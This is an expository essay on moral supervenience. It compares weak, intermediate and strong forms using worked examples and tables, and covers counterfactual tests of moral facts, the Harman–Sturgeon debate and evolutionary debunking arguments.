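A single world is enough to show the difference between the intermediate and strong forms. In it, Ann, Bea and Cat stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle in otherwise empty space. The base contains only repeatable properties, so being Ann is not one of them. All three have the same base properties, and each is related to the other two in the same way, but only Ann is good.

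A world can be mapped onto itself, and its three people can be paired with themselves or one another in six ways. All six mappings preserve the base, because the three people match completely, including in their relations. But a mapping preserves goodness only if it pairs Ann with herself.

| Ann's partner | Bea's partner | Cat's partner | Preserves the base | Preserves goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
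| Ann | Bea | Cat | yes | yes |
| Ann | Cat | Bea | yes | yes |
| Bea | Ann | Cat | yes | no |
| Bea | Cat | Ann | yes | no |
| Cat | Ann | Bea | yes | no |
| Cat | Bea | Ann | yes | no |

Strong global supervenience requires all six mappings to preserve goodness, and only two do, so this world is a counterexample. Intermediate supervenience requires only one mapping to preserve goodness, so this world alone doesn't violate it. A second world with the same base facts but two good people would violate it, because no one-to-one mapping can match one good person with two. Intermediate supervenience therefore allows the base facts to determine that exactly one of the three people is good without determining which one.

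That is hard to believe of goodness. Someone who called only Ann good would have to say how she differs from Bea, which is the question the bank manager's defender could not answer. The world also violates weak individual supervenience, since Ann and Bea have the same base properties and live in the same world. As Shagrir and Bennett have both argued, only strong global supervenience ensures that the distribution of base properties determines who has the supervening ones.

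Leuenberger objects that the strong form goes beyond what people ordinarily mean by global supervenience. The usual slogan is that no two worlds differ in one way without differing in another, and Ann's case involves only one world. He also gives an example from mathematics. If numbers have no fundamental properties, some mapping swaps seven with nine and preserves everything fundamental. It does not preserve being prime, so primeness fails to supervene on the fundamental properties in the strong sense, even if no two worlds have the same distribution of fundamental properties. Leuenberger may well be right about the slogan, but for moral properties the extra strength is welcome because it rules out Ann's unexplained advantage.

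Another drawback of the intermediate form is that it lacks some of the logical features people expect of supervenience. Leuenberger considers two properties. Tallest is the property of being the tallest giraffe, or the number seven if there are no giraffes. Smartest is the property of being the smartest animal, or the number nine if there are no animals. In every world, exactly one thing has each property. By contrast, everything has the property of self-identity, and every mapping preserves it.

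1. Tallest supervenes on self-identity. Between any two worlds of the same size, some mapping pairs the thing that is Tallest in one with the thing that is Tallest in the other, and it also preserves self-identity.
2. Self-identity supervenes on Smartest, because any mapping that preserves Smartest preserves self-identity too.
3. Tallest does not supervene on Smartest. One thing can be both in one world, while in another world of the same size two different things have the two properties, and then no mapping preserves both.

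So intermediate supervenience is not transitive. Even if moral facts supervened in this sense on psychological and social facts, and those supervened on physical facts, it would not follow that moral facts supervene on physical facts. The example also shows that adding to the base can destroy supervenience, since Tallest supervenes on self-identity alone but not on self-identity together with Smartest. A larger base would therefore not always make the claim safer. Finally, Tallest and Smartest each supervene on self-identity, but the pair does not. Goodness and rightness might likewise each supervene on a base even if moral properties as a whole do not.

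### Whether worlds settle individuals

Strong individual supervenience implies all three global forms. If a mapping preserved base properties but not some moral property, it would pair two things that match in their base properties and differ morally, which strong individual supervenience rules out. The controversy has been about whether the converse holds, that is, whether individuals that match in their base properties must also match morally if worlds that match in their base properties must.

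In 1984 Kim thought he had proved that "global supervenience is nothing but strong supervenience". Bradford Petrie replied in 1987 with an example of two worlds, each containing two objects, with one base property P and one supervening property S.

| World | Object | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | yes | yes |
| 1 | y | yes | no |
| 2 | x* | yes | no |
| 2 | y* | no | no |

The objects x and x* both have P, but only x has S, so S does not strongly supervene on P. But two things have P in the first world and only one has it in the second, so the worlds differ in their distribution of P and are not a counterexample to global supervenience. Kim conceded this and added that the first world alone violates weak individual supervenience.

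Paull and Sider's *In Defense of Global Supervenience* (1992) identified a gap in this argument. Global supervenience is a claim about all worlds, so two worlds that are consistent with it are not enough to show that it holds. Petrie could not stipulate that there are no others, because the person giving an example does not decide which worlds are possible. To show that there are other worlds, and that they create a problem for his argument, Paull and Sider used a principle of isolation, according to which, for any object in any world, there is a world where an exact intrinsic duplicate of that object exists alone.

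Suppose that P and S are intrinsic and that Petrie's objects have no parts. By the principle, there is a world containing only a duplicate of x, which has P and S, and another containing only a duplicate of x*, which has P but not S. These two worlds match in P but differ in S, so global supervenience fails too, and Petrie's example does not show that it can hold without the individual form.

Pérez Otero defends Petrie by arguing that Petrie asked only whether one claim *logically* implies the other. "There are ravens" does not logically imply "there are black ravens", even if every possible raven is black. That seems a fair reading of Petrie, and of the formal proof that Kim had attempted. But Pérez Otero agrees that anyone who wants to use global supervenience as a weaker kind of dependence needs actual sets of properties for which it holds and the strong individual form does not.

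Paull and Sider gave an example in which global supervenience holds but individual supervenience fails. In a moral version of it, the base contains two properties, having plenty and being in need, and M is the property of having plenty in a world where someone is in need. Any two worlds with the same distribution of plenty and need have the same distribution of M, because M is defined only in terms of plenty and need. So M globally supervenes on the base. Suppose Alice has plenty in a world where Bob is in need, and Carl has plenty but is alone in his world. Alice and Carl have the same base properties, since both have plenty and neither is in need, but only Alice has M. The isolation argument does not work here, because a duplicate of Alice in an otherwise empty world would not have M.

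James Klagge objected in 1995 that Alice has another property that Carl lacks, namely having plenty while something else exists. This is true, but Paull and Sider had stipulated a base of just two properties, and that is not one of them. Klagge was right, though, that the example works because M is extrinsic, meaning that whether something has it depends on other things, while the base contains only intrinsic properties. The two colleagues' utterances differ for the same reason.

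Kim also objected that global supervenience is too weak to count as dependence. He imagined a world like ours except for one extra ammonia molecule in a ring of Saturn. Because the two worlds are not exact physical duplicates, global supervenience permits any mental difference between them, so the other world might contain no minds. Global supervenience of the moral likewise permits the wrongness of a genocide to depend on an atom on Mars.

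Paull and Sider reply that a parallel argument would defeat strong individual supervenience too, since it permits a near-duplicate of George Bush, with a single atom out of place in his brain, to have no mind. They answer the molecule case with a dilemma. If the mental difference is intrinsic to some part of the world that does not include the molecule, then isolating that part of each world gives two worlds that match physically but differ mentally, which global supervenience rules out. If there is no such part, then minds do depend on the molecule, however bizarre that is. Moyer points out that having a mind might instead depend on facts about the world as a whole, such as its laws. Still, the comparison with Bush seems enough to show that Kim's complaint is not a reason to prefer individual to global supervenience.

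### When the forms coincide

The later results are about when it makes no difference which form one uses. Unless otherwise noted, they concern strong global supervenience, and each depends on an assumption about the properties involved.

Robert Stalnaker proved in 1996 that strong global supervenience implies strong individual supervenience if the base contains everything that one can build from its members with "not", "and", "or", "all", "some" and "is identical to", including infinitely long combinations. The proof starts with a description of an entire world in base terms: there are exactly so many things, the first has these properties, it stands in these relations to the second, and so on. Removing "there is" from the front of one thing's entry leaves a description of a single property that specifies the thing's place in the whole world. Anything else with that property must be in a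 world with the same distribution of base properties, and some base-preserving mapping must match the two things with each other. By strong global supervenience, that mapping also preserves moral properties, so the two things have the same moral properties. In the example of Alice and Carl, the enlarged base contains the property of having plenty while someone is in need, so the example is no longer a counterexample.

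Other results restrict both sets of properties to intrinsic ones. Oron Shagrir (2002) and Karen Bennett (2004) argued that strong individual and strong global supervenience are then equivalent, and Bennett argued that even weak global supervenience is enough for strong individual supervenience. The argument uses Paull and Sider's principle of isolation. The same reasoning changes the verdict on Ann, Bea and Cat. If goodness is intrinsic, there is a world containing only a duplicate of Ann, who is good, and another containing only a duplicate of Bea, who is not. These worlds match in their base properties, but no mapping between them preserves goodness, so even weak global supervenience fails. The case is compatible with intermediate supervenience only if goodness is extrinsic.

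Moyer argues that weak and strong *individual* supervenience are also equivalent for intrinsic properties. His recombination principle states that for any two things in any two worlds, some world contains intrinsic duplicates of both. Some world therefore contains duplicates of both the comforting lie from the utilitarian world and its twin from the Kantian world. If rightness is intrinsic, one duplicate is right and the other wrong, which violates weak supervenience. To keep weak supervenience, someone who thinks both worlds are possible must say that rightness is not intrinsic, because it depends on which moral principle holds in a world. Moyer's argument allows this. He treats the recombination principle as part of what "intrinsic" means and accepts that the real question is whether the properties that interest us are intrinsic in that sense.

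Moyer extends the equivalence to what he calls local properties, which depend only on what happens in some chunk of space and time containing the thing that has them. Breaking a promise is plausibly local, because a large enough chunk will contain the promise, the person who made it and the act that breaks it. Being the tallest person in the world is not local, because it depends on there being nobody taller anywhere. He thinks moral properties do not depend on the whole world in this way. Saving a drowning girl would still be virtuous whatever existed in a remote, unrelated part of the universe. His claim is persuasive for rescues, but less so if having plenty is wrong whenever anyone, anywhere, is in need.

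Moyer concludes that philosophers should drop weak and global supervenience and use the strong individual form. He thinks the global and strong individual claims are equivalent in the cases philosophers care about, because families as rich as the natural or the non-moral already contain relational properties. Pérez Otero reaches a similar view from the fact that the global form needs relations in its base. If they are right, and the base contains all repeatable non-moral properties, including relational ones, then whether we compare acts or worlds makes no difference to whether moral supervenience is true. The main reservation is about Stalnaker's assumption, since some metaphysicians deny that negating or combining properties always yields a further property, and the base people have in mind often leaves out some of the results. For example, a cat isn't igneous, but we would not normally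 say that this gives it a geological property.

### Basic moral facts as general facts

In *Morality is global* (2024), Wolfgang Schwarz thinks metaethics goes wrong by looking for morality in particular acts, people or outcomes. On his view, the basic moral facts are not about any particular act. An act is good because it has certain non-moral properties and a general principle connects those properties with goodness.

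Schwarz draws a comparison with arithmetic. The number of pens on his desk is prime because there are three pens, the number of three things is 3, and 3 is prime. Only the fact about the pens is specific to the desk. It would make no sense to grant that another desk also has three pens on it and then wonder whether their number is prime. Consciousness seems different. Whether a creature is conscious looks like a basic fact about that creature, so one can wonder whether another creature that matched it in every other respect would be conscious too.

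Schwarz uses this to explain both individual forms. Weak supervenience holds because goodness is always derivative. If acts are good only by way of general principles, two matching acts in the same world fall under the same principles and are equally good. Strong supervenience holds because we take those principles to be metaphysically necessary, so they apply in every world.

The explanation of the weak form is good, and it gives Hare a way to explain how worlds could be uniform inside and yet differ from each other. It also covers Ann's case, because any principle that makes her good on the basis of repeatable properties makes Bea and Cat good as well. The explanation of the strong form depends entirely on the principles being necessary. Someone who believes in both the utilitarian and the Kantian world denies that they are necessary, but can accept everything else Schwarz says.

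Schwarz also uses "global" in an unusual sense. He claims that certain moral facts are basic, and he uses this claim to explain why individual acts match. One can accept his view without comparing two whole worlds.

### Choosing a form

Weak individual supervenience is enough to require consistency within a single world. It rules out, for example, condemning one of two matching thefts in the same story and excusing the other. Thought experiments usually need a stronger claim because they compare acts in different worlds. Anyone who asks whether the manager's act would still have been wrong in other circumstances relies on strong individual supervenience, with relational properties in the base.

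Strong global supervenience is more convenient when we don't know which surroundings matter, or when the moral property and the base properties belong to different things. A company's pay scheme may be unjust because of how it affects people outside the company, and comparing whole worlds includes those people without a special clause. Arguments for physicalism also need the strong global form. Under the weak form, a physical duplicate of our world could contain the same number of good people, but they could be quite different people. The intermediate form generally rules this out, but it leaves open which of several exactly matching people, such as Ann, Bea and Cat, is good.

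Schmitt and Schroeder note in *Supervenience Arguments under Relaxed Assumptions* (2009) that Kim argued that strong supervenience is sufficient for reduction, while Jackson argued that global supervenience is. These arguments are hard to compare because authors often don't specify which form of global supervenience they mean. Shagrir and Bennett both suggested that people frequently mean the intermediate form, although Shagrir decided in 2013 that the strong global form better captures the idea. Philosophers have found few uses for the weak global form. Sider once used it to explain how a statue and the lump of clay it is made of could be two things in the same place, but he withdrew the proposal in 2008.

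## Testing the claim by changing one fact at a time

A natural way to test moral supervenience is to imagine a case, change one fact in it and see what follows. To test supervenience itself, we keep every base fact fixed and try to change a moral fact. If we instead change a base fact and check whether the moral verdict changes, we are testing whether that base fact matters morally.

### Which fact to change

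In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's bank manager case, we hold the non-moral facts fixed and try to imagine a duplicate of the theft that is morally right. If even one such duplicate is possible, supervenience is false. We can't look for the duplicate, so the result depends on a judgment about what is possible. Most people cannot conceive of a right duplicate and infer that there could not be one. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, argues from conceivability that such a duplicate is possible, on the assumption that non-naturalism is true. Rosen thinks that the duplicate is only normatively impossible.

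Suppose instead that the client consented to the withdrawal. The act is probably no longer wrong, so consent matters. If the manager had worn a different tie, the act would have been just as wrong, so the tie doesn't matter. Neither result could count against supervenience, which says that *if* two cases differ morally, they also differ in the base. Changing a base fact makes the two cases differ in the base, so the claim holds for that pair whether or not they differ morally.

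### Eight versions of one act

In a small example, the base consists of three facts: whether someone takes money from another person's drawer, whether the owner consents, and whether a life depends on having the money at once. Each either holds or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or profiles. We stipulate that the person acts wrongly if and only if they take the money without consent when no life depends on it.

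| Takes the money | Owner consents | A life depends on it | Verdict | Single changes that would alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | wrong | any of the three |
| yes | yes | no | not wrong | withdrawing the consent |
| yes | no | yes | not wrong | removing the need |
| yes | yes | yes | not wrong | none |
| no | no | no | not wrong | taking the money |
| no | yes | no | not wrong | none |
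| no | no | yes | not wrong | none |
| no | yes | yes | not wrong | none |

Each of the eight profiles differs from three others in exactly one fact, which makes 8 × 3 ÷ 2 = 12 pairs. The verdict differs in only three pairs, those that include the profile with the verdict "wrong". In the other nine, a non-moral fact changes but the verdict stays the same.

So most single changes have no effect on the verdict, even though all three facts matter. Four of the twelve pairs differ in consent, but the verdict changes in just one of them. Consent makes no difference if nobody takes the money, or if a life depends on it. Someone who examined only emergencies would wrongly conclude that consent never matters.

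The stipulated verdicts are open to dispute. Some people will think it wrong to leave the money in the drawer when it could save a life, whether or not the owner consents. They would mark two more profiles as wrong, and then seven of the twelve changes would alter the verdict. This is a disagreement about which facts matter and how. People on both sides can accept supervenience, because it requires only that no profile have two verdicts. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign one of two verdicts to each of the eight profiles, and all of them respect supervenience. In 218 of them, changing each of the three facts alters the verdict in at least one case. In two of them, either everything is wrong or nothing is, so no change in the base alters the verdict.

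Supervenience fails only if the same profile has both verdicts, as it would if two people each took money without consent or need and only one of them acted wrongly. In mathematical terms, supervenience means that the verdict is a function of the profile. Strong supervenience requires the same function in every possible world, while weak supervenience allows the function to differ between worlds.

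The three listed facts are far from a complete base. Suppose a woman takes the money without consent and without need, but is recovering what the owner stole from her the day before. She fits the first row of the table, yet many people would excuse her. Her case refutes supervenience on the three facts, but not on all the non-moral facts, because those include the earlier theft.

The two doctors in Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977) illustrate the same point. The first can save either one badly injured patient or five others, and ought to save the five. The second could save five patients by cutting up a healthy person and distributing the organs, but must not. Both doctors choose between one death and five. If the base contained only those numbers, the pair would be a counterexample to supervenience. With a fuller base, the pair is evidence that something besides the numbers matters,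 perhaps the difference between killing someone and failing to save someone. Whether two cases test supervenience or only the importance of some fact therefore depends on which facts the tester includes in the base.

### Getting from one case to the other

The two hospital cases differ in many ways. To find the difference that matters, one can change the facts one by one until the first case becomes the second. If supervenience holds and the two cases have different verdicts, at least one step must change the verdict.

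To prove this, let p₀, p₁, …, pₙ be the profiles from the first case to the last, each differing from the one before it in a single fact, and let v(p) be the verdict on profile p. If no step changed the verdict, then v(p₀) = v(p₁) = … = v(pₙ), so the first and last cases would have the same verdict, contrary to our assumption.

This guarantees that the verdict changes at some step, but the fact changed at that step may not be solely responsible for the change. Suppose we start with the wrongful taking and end with a taking that has the owner's consent and is also needed to save a life. Whichever of these two facts we add first changes the verdict, and the second has no further effect. Either fact alone would have been enough to excuse the act, so it would be a mistake to attribute the change only to the one we happened to add first.

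The proof also assumes that every profile along the way is possible, since an impossible profile has no verdict to compare. Suppose the base includes the facts that a thief took the client's whole balance and that the theft left the account empty. Neither fact can change without the other. If emptying the account was cruel and taking half of it would not have been, then both facts change when the verdict does, and no single change accounts for the moral difference. The number of steps must also be finite. If an act were wrong exactly when it harmed infinitely many people, one could remove its victims one at a time forever without reaching an act that was not wrong.

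### What would have been the case

In the table, the other two facts stay fixed by stipulation. An everyday conditional, such as "If the client had consented, the withdrawal would not have been wrong," comes with no such stipulation. On David Lewis's account, which most philosophers treat as standard, we consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the client consented. The conditional is true if the withdrawal is not wrong in those worlds. We ignore worlds in which the client consented at gunpoint, because they differ from ours more than the consent requires.

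P □→ Q means "if P had been the case, Q would have been the case." It is true if some world where P and Q both hold is closer to ours than any world where P holds and Q doesn't. It is also trivially true if there is no possible world where P holds, and this second condition matters a great deal for arguments about moral belief.

In the closest worlds where the client consented, other facts differ too. The manager asked, the client knew about the withdrawal, and the next bank statement did not come as a shock. A world with the consent but none of its usual causes and effects would be stranger, and so further from ours, than one in which they all change together.

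A conditional can therefore be true without showing that the fact it mentions made the difference. Suppose the money in the drawer belongs to a miser who would have consented only to save a life. In the closest world where he consents, a life depends on the money. "If he had consented, taking the money would not have been wrong" is then true, but two facts have changed, and either could explain why taking the money is not wrong. To test whether his consent would have been enough, we have to stipulate that nobody needs the money, even though that means considering a more distant world.

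Moral principles also stay the same in the closest worlds. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, considers what would have been the case if Bush's invasion of Iraq had not been wrong. One might say that the invasion would have been different, with a better cause or fewer deaths. We don't consider a world where exactly the same invasion is right because the moral principles are different. Clarke-Doane points out that this holds even if the basic moral principles are contingent, because worlds with different principles are presumably further away than worlds with a different invasion. We treat the laws of nature in much the same way. If someone had dropped a vase, it would have broken, and worlds without gravity are irrelevant to that, whether or not they are possible.

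For this reason, conditionals about particular acts cannot show how strong the necessity in supervenience is. In the utilitarian world, it is right to tell a lie that spares a widow some grief. Suppose a woman there says that the lie would have been wrong if it had caused more grief than it spared. She is correct whether or not the Kantian world is possible, because that world is not among the closest ones in either case. People who disagree about whether moral principles could have been different can agree on all such conditionals, so neither side can use them as evidence.

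### The burning cat and the vapour trail

Philosophers also use these conditionals to ask whether moral facts explain anything, in particular our moral beliefs. Harman imagines someone who rounds a corner and sees a group of young people pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. The person sees that this is wrong without having to work it out. A physicist who notices a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may likewise think, "There goes a proton." Harman counts both thoughts as observations because they are immediate judgments, made without conscious reasoning.

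He argues that only the physicist's thought is evidence of something beyond the person who has it. A good explanation of why the physicist had the thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations alone explained the thought equally well, it would not be evidence for protons. To explain why the observer thinks burning the cat is wrong, it seems enough to mention that the children are burning it and that the observer's moral outlook condemns such things. Whether the act really is wrong appears to be "totally irrelevant" to why anyone thinks so.

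Harman considers two ways in which morality might still help explain what we observe. The children might burn the cat because it is wrong, but then their belief that it is wrong moves them, and it could do so even if it were false. Morality might also be like mathematics, since numbers cannot affect our senses either, but scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe and never seem to need moral principles to do so. He concludes that we should take seriously the view that there are no moral facts. He doesn't think he has proved it, because we can have evidence even for claims that explain no particular observation, such as claims about the average American.

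Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) with a test of irrelevance, according to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009). If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining some fact, that fact would still have held if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon supposed for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and found several that didn't look irrelevant.

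- Without his depravity, Hitler would never have given the order to murder the Jews, and we would not think him depraved.
- If slavery had been a less bad institution, the movement against it in the United States would have grown more slowly.
- If what the children did to the cat had not been wrong, we would not have thought it wrong.

All three rely on supervenience. Hitler could not have failed to be depraved while staying the same in every other respect. He would have had to lack the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led to his orders, so he would not have given them. Sturgeon adds that whether someone's judgment would have changed along with the moral facts is usually an empirical question. A person who hates children and condemns anything they enjoy would have condemned them whatever they were doing to the cat, so the wrongness of the act does not explain that person's judgment.

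Harman can answer that he was instead asking whether we would have judged Hitler differently if his psychology and actions had been exactly as they were but he had not been depraved. Surely we would not have. As in the bank manager's case, the base stays fixed and a moral fact changes, but here the question is what people would have believed.

Sturgeon grants that our judgment would have been the same, but denies that this is a special problem for ethics. To imagine someone with Hitler's record who isn't depraved, we must imagine that our background moral assumptions are wildly mistaken, including the assumption that only a depraved person would order the murder of millions. A physicist whose background theories were equally mistaken would also go on "observing" protons where there were none.

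This seems right as a point about evidence, since both kinds of observation depend on prior theory, but the comparison between the two conditionals is less exact. Vapour trails without protons are possible, so we can ask what a physicist would believe if they occurred. If strong supervenience is true, however, no possible world contains a man with Hitler's psychology and record who isn't depraved, so Lewis's account makes any conditional about such a man trivially true.

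Sturgeon's test may also be too easy to pass. Another set of slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describes Donald, who rudely shouts "Boo!" in a crowded room while a tape recorder is running. If Donald had not been rude, he would not have shouted, and there would be no "Boo!" on the tape. His rudeness therefore passes the test, even though the recorder responded only to the sound. One could dispute the conditional, since Donald might have avoided being rude by shouting in an empty room, which would have produced the same tape. But the example works if he would have kept quiet rather than left the room. Almost any property that supervenes on the causes of an event will pass, whether or not it has any effect of its own.

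For every moral explanation, there also seems to be an equally good non-moral one. We can explain Hitler's orders by his racism and paranoia, without mentioning depravity. A naturalist can reply that being depraved consists in having traits like these, so depravity explains whatever they explain, but a non-naturalist cannot say this. Whether Sturgeon's examples answer Harman therefore depends on whether moral properties reduce to natural ones, which the conditionals alone don't settle.

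### "If the moral truths had been different"

Michael Ruse, Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have given Harman's argument an evolutionary form. They argue that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs and would have shaped them the same way whatever the moral truth was. Ruse described two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality, and claimed that people in both would think and act alike. Philosophers call these debunking arguments because they are meant to remove our justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

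Clarke-Doane examines the conditional these arguments seem to depend on. A belief is *sensitive* if we would not have held it had it been false. Debunkers charge that moral beliefs are insensitive. Clarke-Doane replies by distinguishing beliefs about particular people and acts from beliefs in basic moral principles, which state the conditions under which something has a moral property.

Our belief that Hitler was wicked is sensitive for the reason Sturgeon gave. In the closest worlds where Hitler was not wicked, he was a different kind of man, and people there presumably think better of him. This holds even if the basic moral principles are contingent, because those principles are the same in the closest worlds as in ours.

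Basic principles need a different treatment, because if strong supervenience is true, they could not have been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) give the argument in *Modal Security*. Take a wrong act and combine all its non-moral properties into one long, perhaps infinitely long, property F. By strong supervenience, nothing in any world could have F without being wrong. With W for "is wrong":

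□∀x (Fx → Wx)

So at least one necessary truth connects non-moral properties with wrongness, although it is far more detailed than the principles in books on ethics.

In that case, "if this principle had been false" describes no possible world. On Lewis's account, any conditional that begins with it is trivially true, so our belief in the principle automatically counts as sensitive. Supposing that the moral truths had been different while the base stayed fixed means keeping all eight profiles and replacing the column of verdicts with another of the 256. If strong supervenience is true, this replacement is impossible because the same column applies in every possible world.

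Joyce compared evolution to a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns they took the pill should stop trusting the belief. Clarke-Doane replies that Napoleon could have won, in which case the pill would have produced a false belief. If the basic moral truths are necessary, they could not have been different, so evolution could not have misled us about them in this way.

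Many people will object that if a belief passes a test only because it could not have been false, the result doesn't show anything about how the believer arrived at it. Debunkers have therefore said that the relevant worlds are those that are possible "as a purely conceptual matter", in Street's phrase, which roughly means those we can intelligibly imagine. Street thinks that we can imagine our children's lives being worthless, and that we would have valued them anyway, because parents who valued their children's lives left more descendants.

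Clarke-Doane answers that the same standard would count against beliefs that the debunkers want to keep. Some metaphysicians hold that particles arranged in the shape of a rock never compose a rock, and only the particles exist. If they had been right, we would still have believed in rocks. In a shorter piece, *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane says the same of chairs and of nearly every property that supervenes on others. Our mathematical beliefs, too, would apparently have been the same if the mathematical truths had been different. So if debunkers consider only possible worlds, our belief in the basic moral principles passes the test trivially, and if they include impossible ones, hardly any belief in a necessary truth passes.

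In *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle*, Leng describes a way to distinguish among necessary truths that Matthew Bedke has suggested. Bedke asks what follows if one of our beliefs is false in this world, rather than imagining another world with different moral facts. If water is not H₂O, we have to explain what produced all the misleading evidence. But if pain is not bad, our explanation of why we believe it is bad can stay the same. Both beliefs are necessarily true if they are true at all, so necessity does not account for the contrast. Leng objects that many other beliefs about supervenient properties may also fail this test, and that the test no longer concerns whether our beliefs vary with the facts, but requires an explanation that connects the two. Bedke could accept this last point and say that such an explanation was what mattered all along.

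Leng's own answer to the debunkers depends on a distinction between two suppositions.

- The moral facts may be different from what we take them to be. A utilitarian can suppose this about the actual world, with every natural fact unchanged, by granting that the Kantian opponent may be right.
- The moral facts could have been different from what they are. This requires a world that differs morally from ours. If supervenience on the natural facts is a conceptual truth, as Smith thinks, then we cannot coherently imagine such a world without imagining different natural facts in it.

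Leng argues that sensitivity concerns what would have been the case if the facts had been different, so the debunker must consider a world with a different natural history and cannot assume that evolution would have produced the same beliefs there. Leng concedes that the required difference might be tiny. Supervenience alone does not rule out a world where our children's lives are worthless and the only non-moral difference from ours is the spin of some distant particle. Evolution would have taken the same course in that world. The reply is that a world where children's lives do not matter would more plausibly be one where children cannot act or suffer, and natural selection would have worked very differently there. This is reasonable, but it is a belief about which facts matter morally, and a debunker is unlikely to let a realist take it for granted.

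One can also keep the moral truths fixed and change the beliefs. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". This suggests that our moral beliefs are not *safe*. A belief is safe if we could not easily have had a false belief about the same or a similar matter by the same method. Even a belief in a necessary truth can be unsafe. Suppose a pill unpredictably makes people either believe or deny a certain theorem. Those who end up believing it could easily have had a false belief instead, even though the theorem is necessarily true.

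According to Clarke-Doane, the question is whether we could *easily* have had the morality of bees. Debunkers themselves often say that natural selection made it almost inevitable that we would have certain moral beliefs. Creatures that thought it good to kill their offspring, for instance, would have left fewer descendants. If the debunkers are right about this, and our core moral beliefs are true, then we could not easily have had false ones instead. Clarke-Doane admits that this is far from showing that our moral beliefs in general are safe.

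Clarke-Doane and Baras argue from a principle they call Modal Security: if evidence undermines a belief without being evidence that the belief is false, it must do so by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. If the principle is true, and evolutionary history gives us no such reason, then that history does not undermine our moral beliefs.

In *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, Bhogal thinks we need an explanation as well. Suppose a friend reports that a coin landed heads fifty times in a row. If the coin was fair, this was an enormous coincidence, so we have reason to doubt either that the coin was fair or that the friend is telling the truth. Non-naturalists believe in moral facts that cause nothing, and think our moral beliefs largely match those facts. Bhogal regards this match as a coincidence of the same kind and concludes that non-naturalists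 have reason to give up one belief or the other. This argument leaves open whether any particular moral belief is justified.

The coin example does not settle the dispute. The run of heads could easily have failed to happen, and a defender of Modal Security can say that this is why it makes us suspicious. Clarke-Doane and Baras hold that an explanatory connection matters only as a sign that a belief is safe and sensitive. Bhogal observes that one could just as well treat safety and sensitivity as signs of an explanatory connection. He tries to settle the dispute by looking at how scientists choose between theories.

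Supervenience helps the realist with beliefs about particular acts, because it links each moral difference to some non-moral difference that we may be able to detect. It doesn't help explain how we came to believe the right basic principles, if we did. Those principles are necessary, so they could not have been false, but someone could still believe them for a bad reason.

### Common mistakes and how to recognise them

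- *Treating a changed verdict as a counterexample to supervenience.* Someone might argue that lying is wrong but lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding is not, so morality cannot supervene on anything. The sign is that the second case comes with an extra fact, here the murderer.
- *Concluding from one comparison that a fact never matters.* Look at the background facts in the cases on offer. If they are always the same, as when every example is an emergency, the fact may still matter elsewhere.
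- *Taking a short description for a complete one.* Two people may judge "he broke a promise" differently without disagreeing about any fully described act. The mistake shows when they defend their verdicts by adding details.
- *Crediting a change to the wrong fact.* The phrase "and then he would also have …" is a warning that several facts have changed together.
- *Reading the strength of the necessity off an everyday conditional.* Ask whether the conditional would still be true if the moral principle behind it were contingent. If it would, it is no evidence that the principle is necessary.
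- *Confusing doubt about the moral facts with a change in them.* If "if slavery had been permissible" could give way to "if it turns out that slavery was permissible" without altering the argument, then the argument is about our possible ignorance of this world, and no other world comes into it.
- *Relying on a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible.* Put the opposite claim after the "if" clause. On Lewis's account, "If 7 had been even, we would have noticed" and "If 7 had been even, we would not have noticed" are both true, so neither is evidence that we are good at arithmetic.

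## Deciding whether the claim is true, and how strong it is

We can't observe other possible worlds, so the evidence for moral supervenience consists of judgments about imagined cases and general convictions about morality. Philosophers have seldom set this evidence out, because most thought the claim too obvious to need it. They mainly disagree about which possible worlds the evidence covers, and in particular whether it covers worlds whose basic moral principles differ from ours, if there are any.

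### The case for the claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from particular cases such as the bank manager's. Each case provides one necessary connection between a moral fact and other facts, and we could produce endless such cases. A single general claim that covers all these connections is simpler than accepting each as a separate truth. In other subjects, too, we prefer theories that unify what we know.

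Joseph Raz argued in 2000 that the general claim explains too little to deserve belief. It doesn't specify which facts make an act cruel or generous, or even guarantee that we could find out. One could reply that it does explain why the particular cases all fit the same pattern, though only in the modest way that the fact that all ravens are black explains the colour of the ravens we have seen. But then Raz's objection is that the claim isn't very useful, which doesn't show that it is false.

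Henry Sidgwick gave a more general reason. In physics we have to accept some arbitrary facts, such as the universe's initial conditions, but in matters of right and wrong, he wrote, "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". He meant this as a rule for moral reasoning, to prevent special pleading. For example, a manager who condemns embezzlement by others but excuses his own has to point to a difference between the cases.

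How strong a supervenience claim Sidgwick's idea supports depends on what needs explaining. If only differences between acts do, then the two matching lies in the utilitarian and Kantian worlds are no problem, because different principles apply to them. To get strong supervenience, we must also deny that the principles can vary from world to world without explanation. Many philosophers find the demand for explanation as compelling for principles as for acts. But the particular cases do little to support extending it to principles, because we normally judge an imagined duplicate of the embezzlement by the principles we already accept.

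Nicholas Sturgeon reaches metaphysical supervenience without relying on such cases. He treats it as an abstract consequence of the best overall empirical theory of what moral facts are. The claim is then as secure as that theory, which for Sturgeon is a form of naturalism.

### What a competent speaker has to know

Hare's argument is about language. If someone told you that one act was right and another wrong, although the two were exactly alike in all other respects, you would be puzzled. If they persisted under questioning, you might suspect that they didn't understand the word "right". This suggests that supervenience is a conceptual truth.

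Defenders of this view also argue that we seem to discover supervenience by finding that we can't conceive of a violation, and many philosophers think that conceivability primarily reveals facts about our concepts. They add that we can unmysteriously learn about our own concepts just by thinking, whereas it would be mysterious if we could learn a substantive fact about the world that way.

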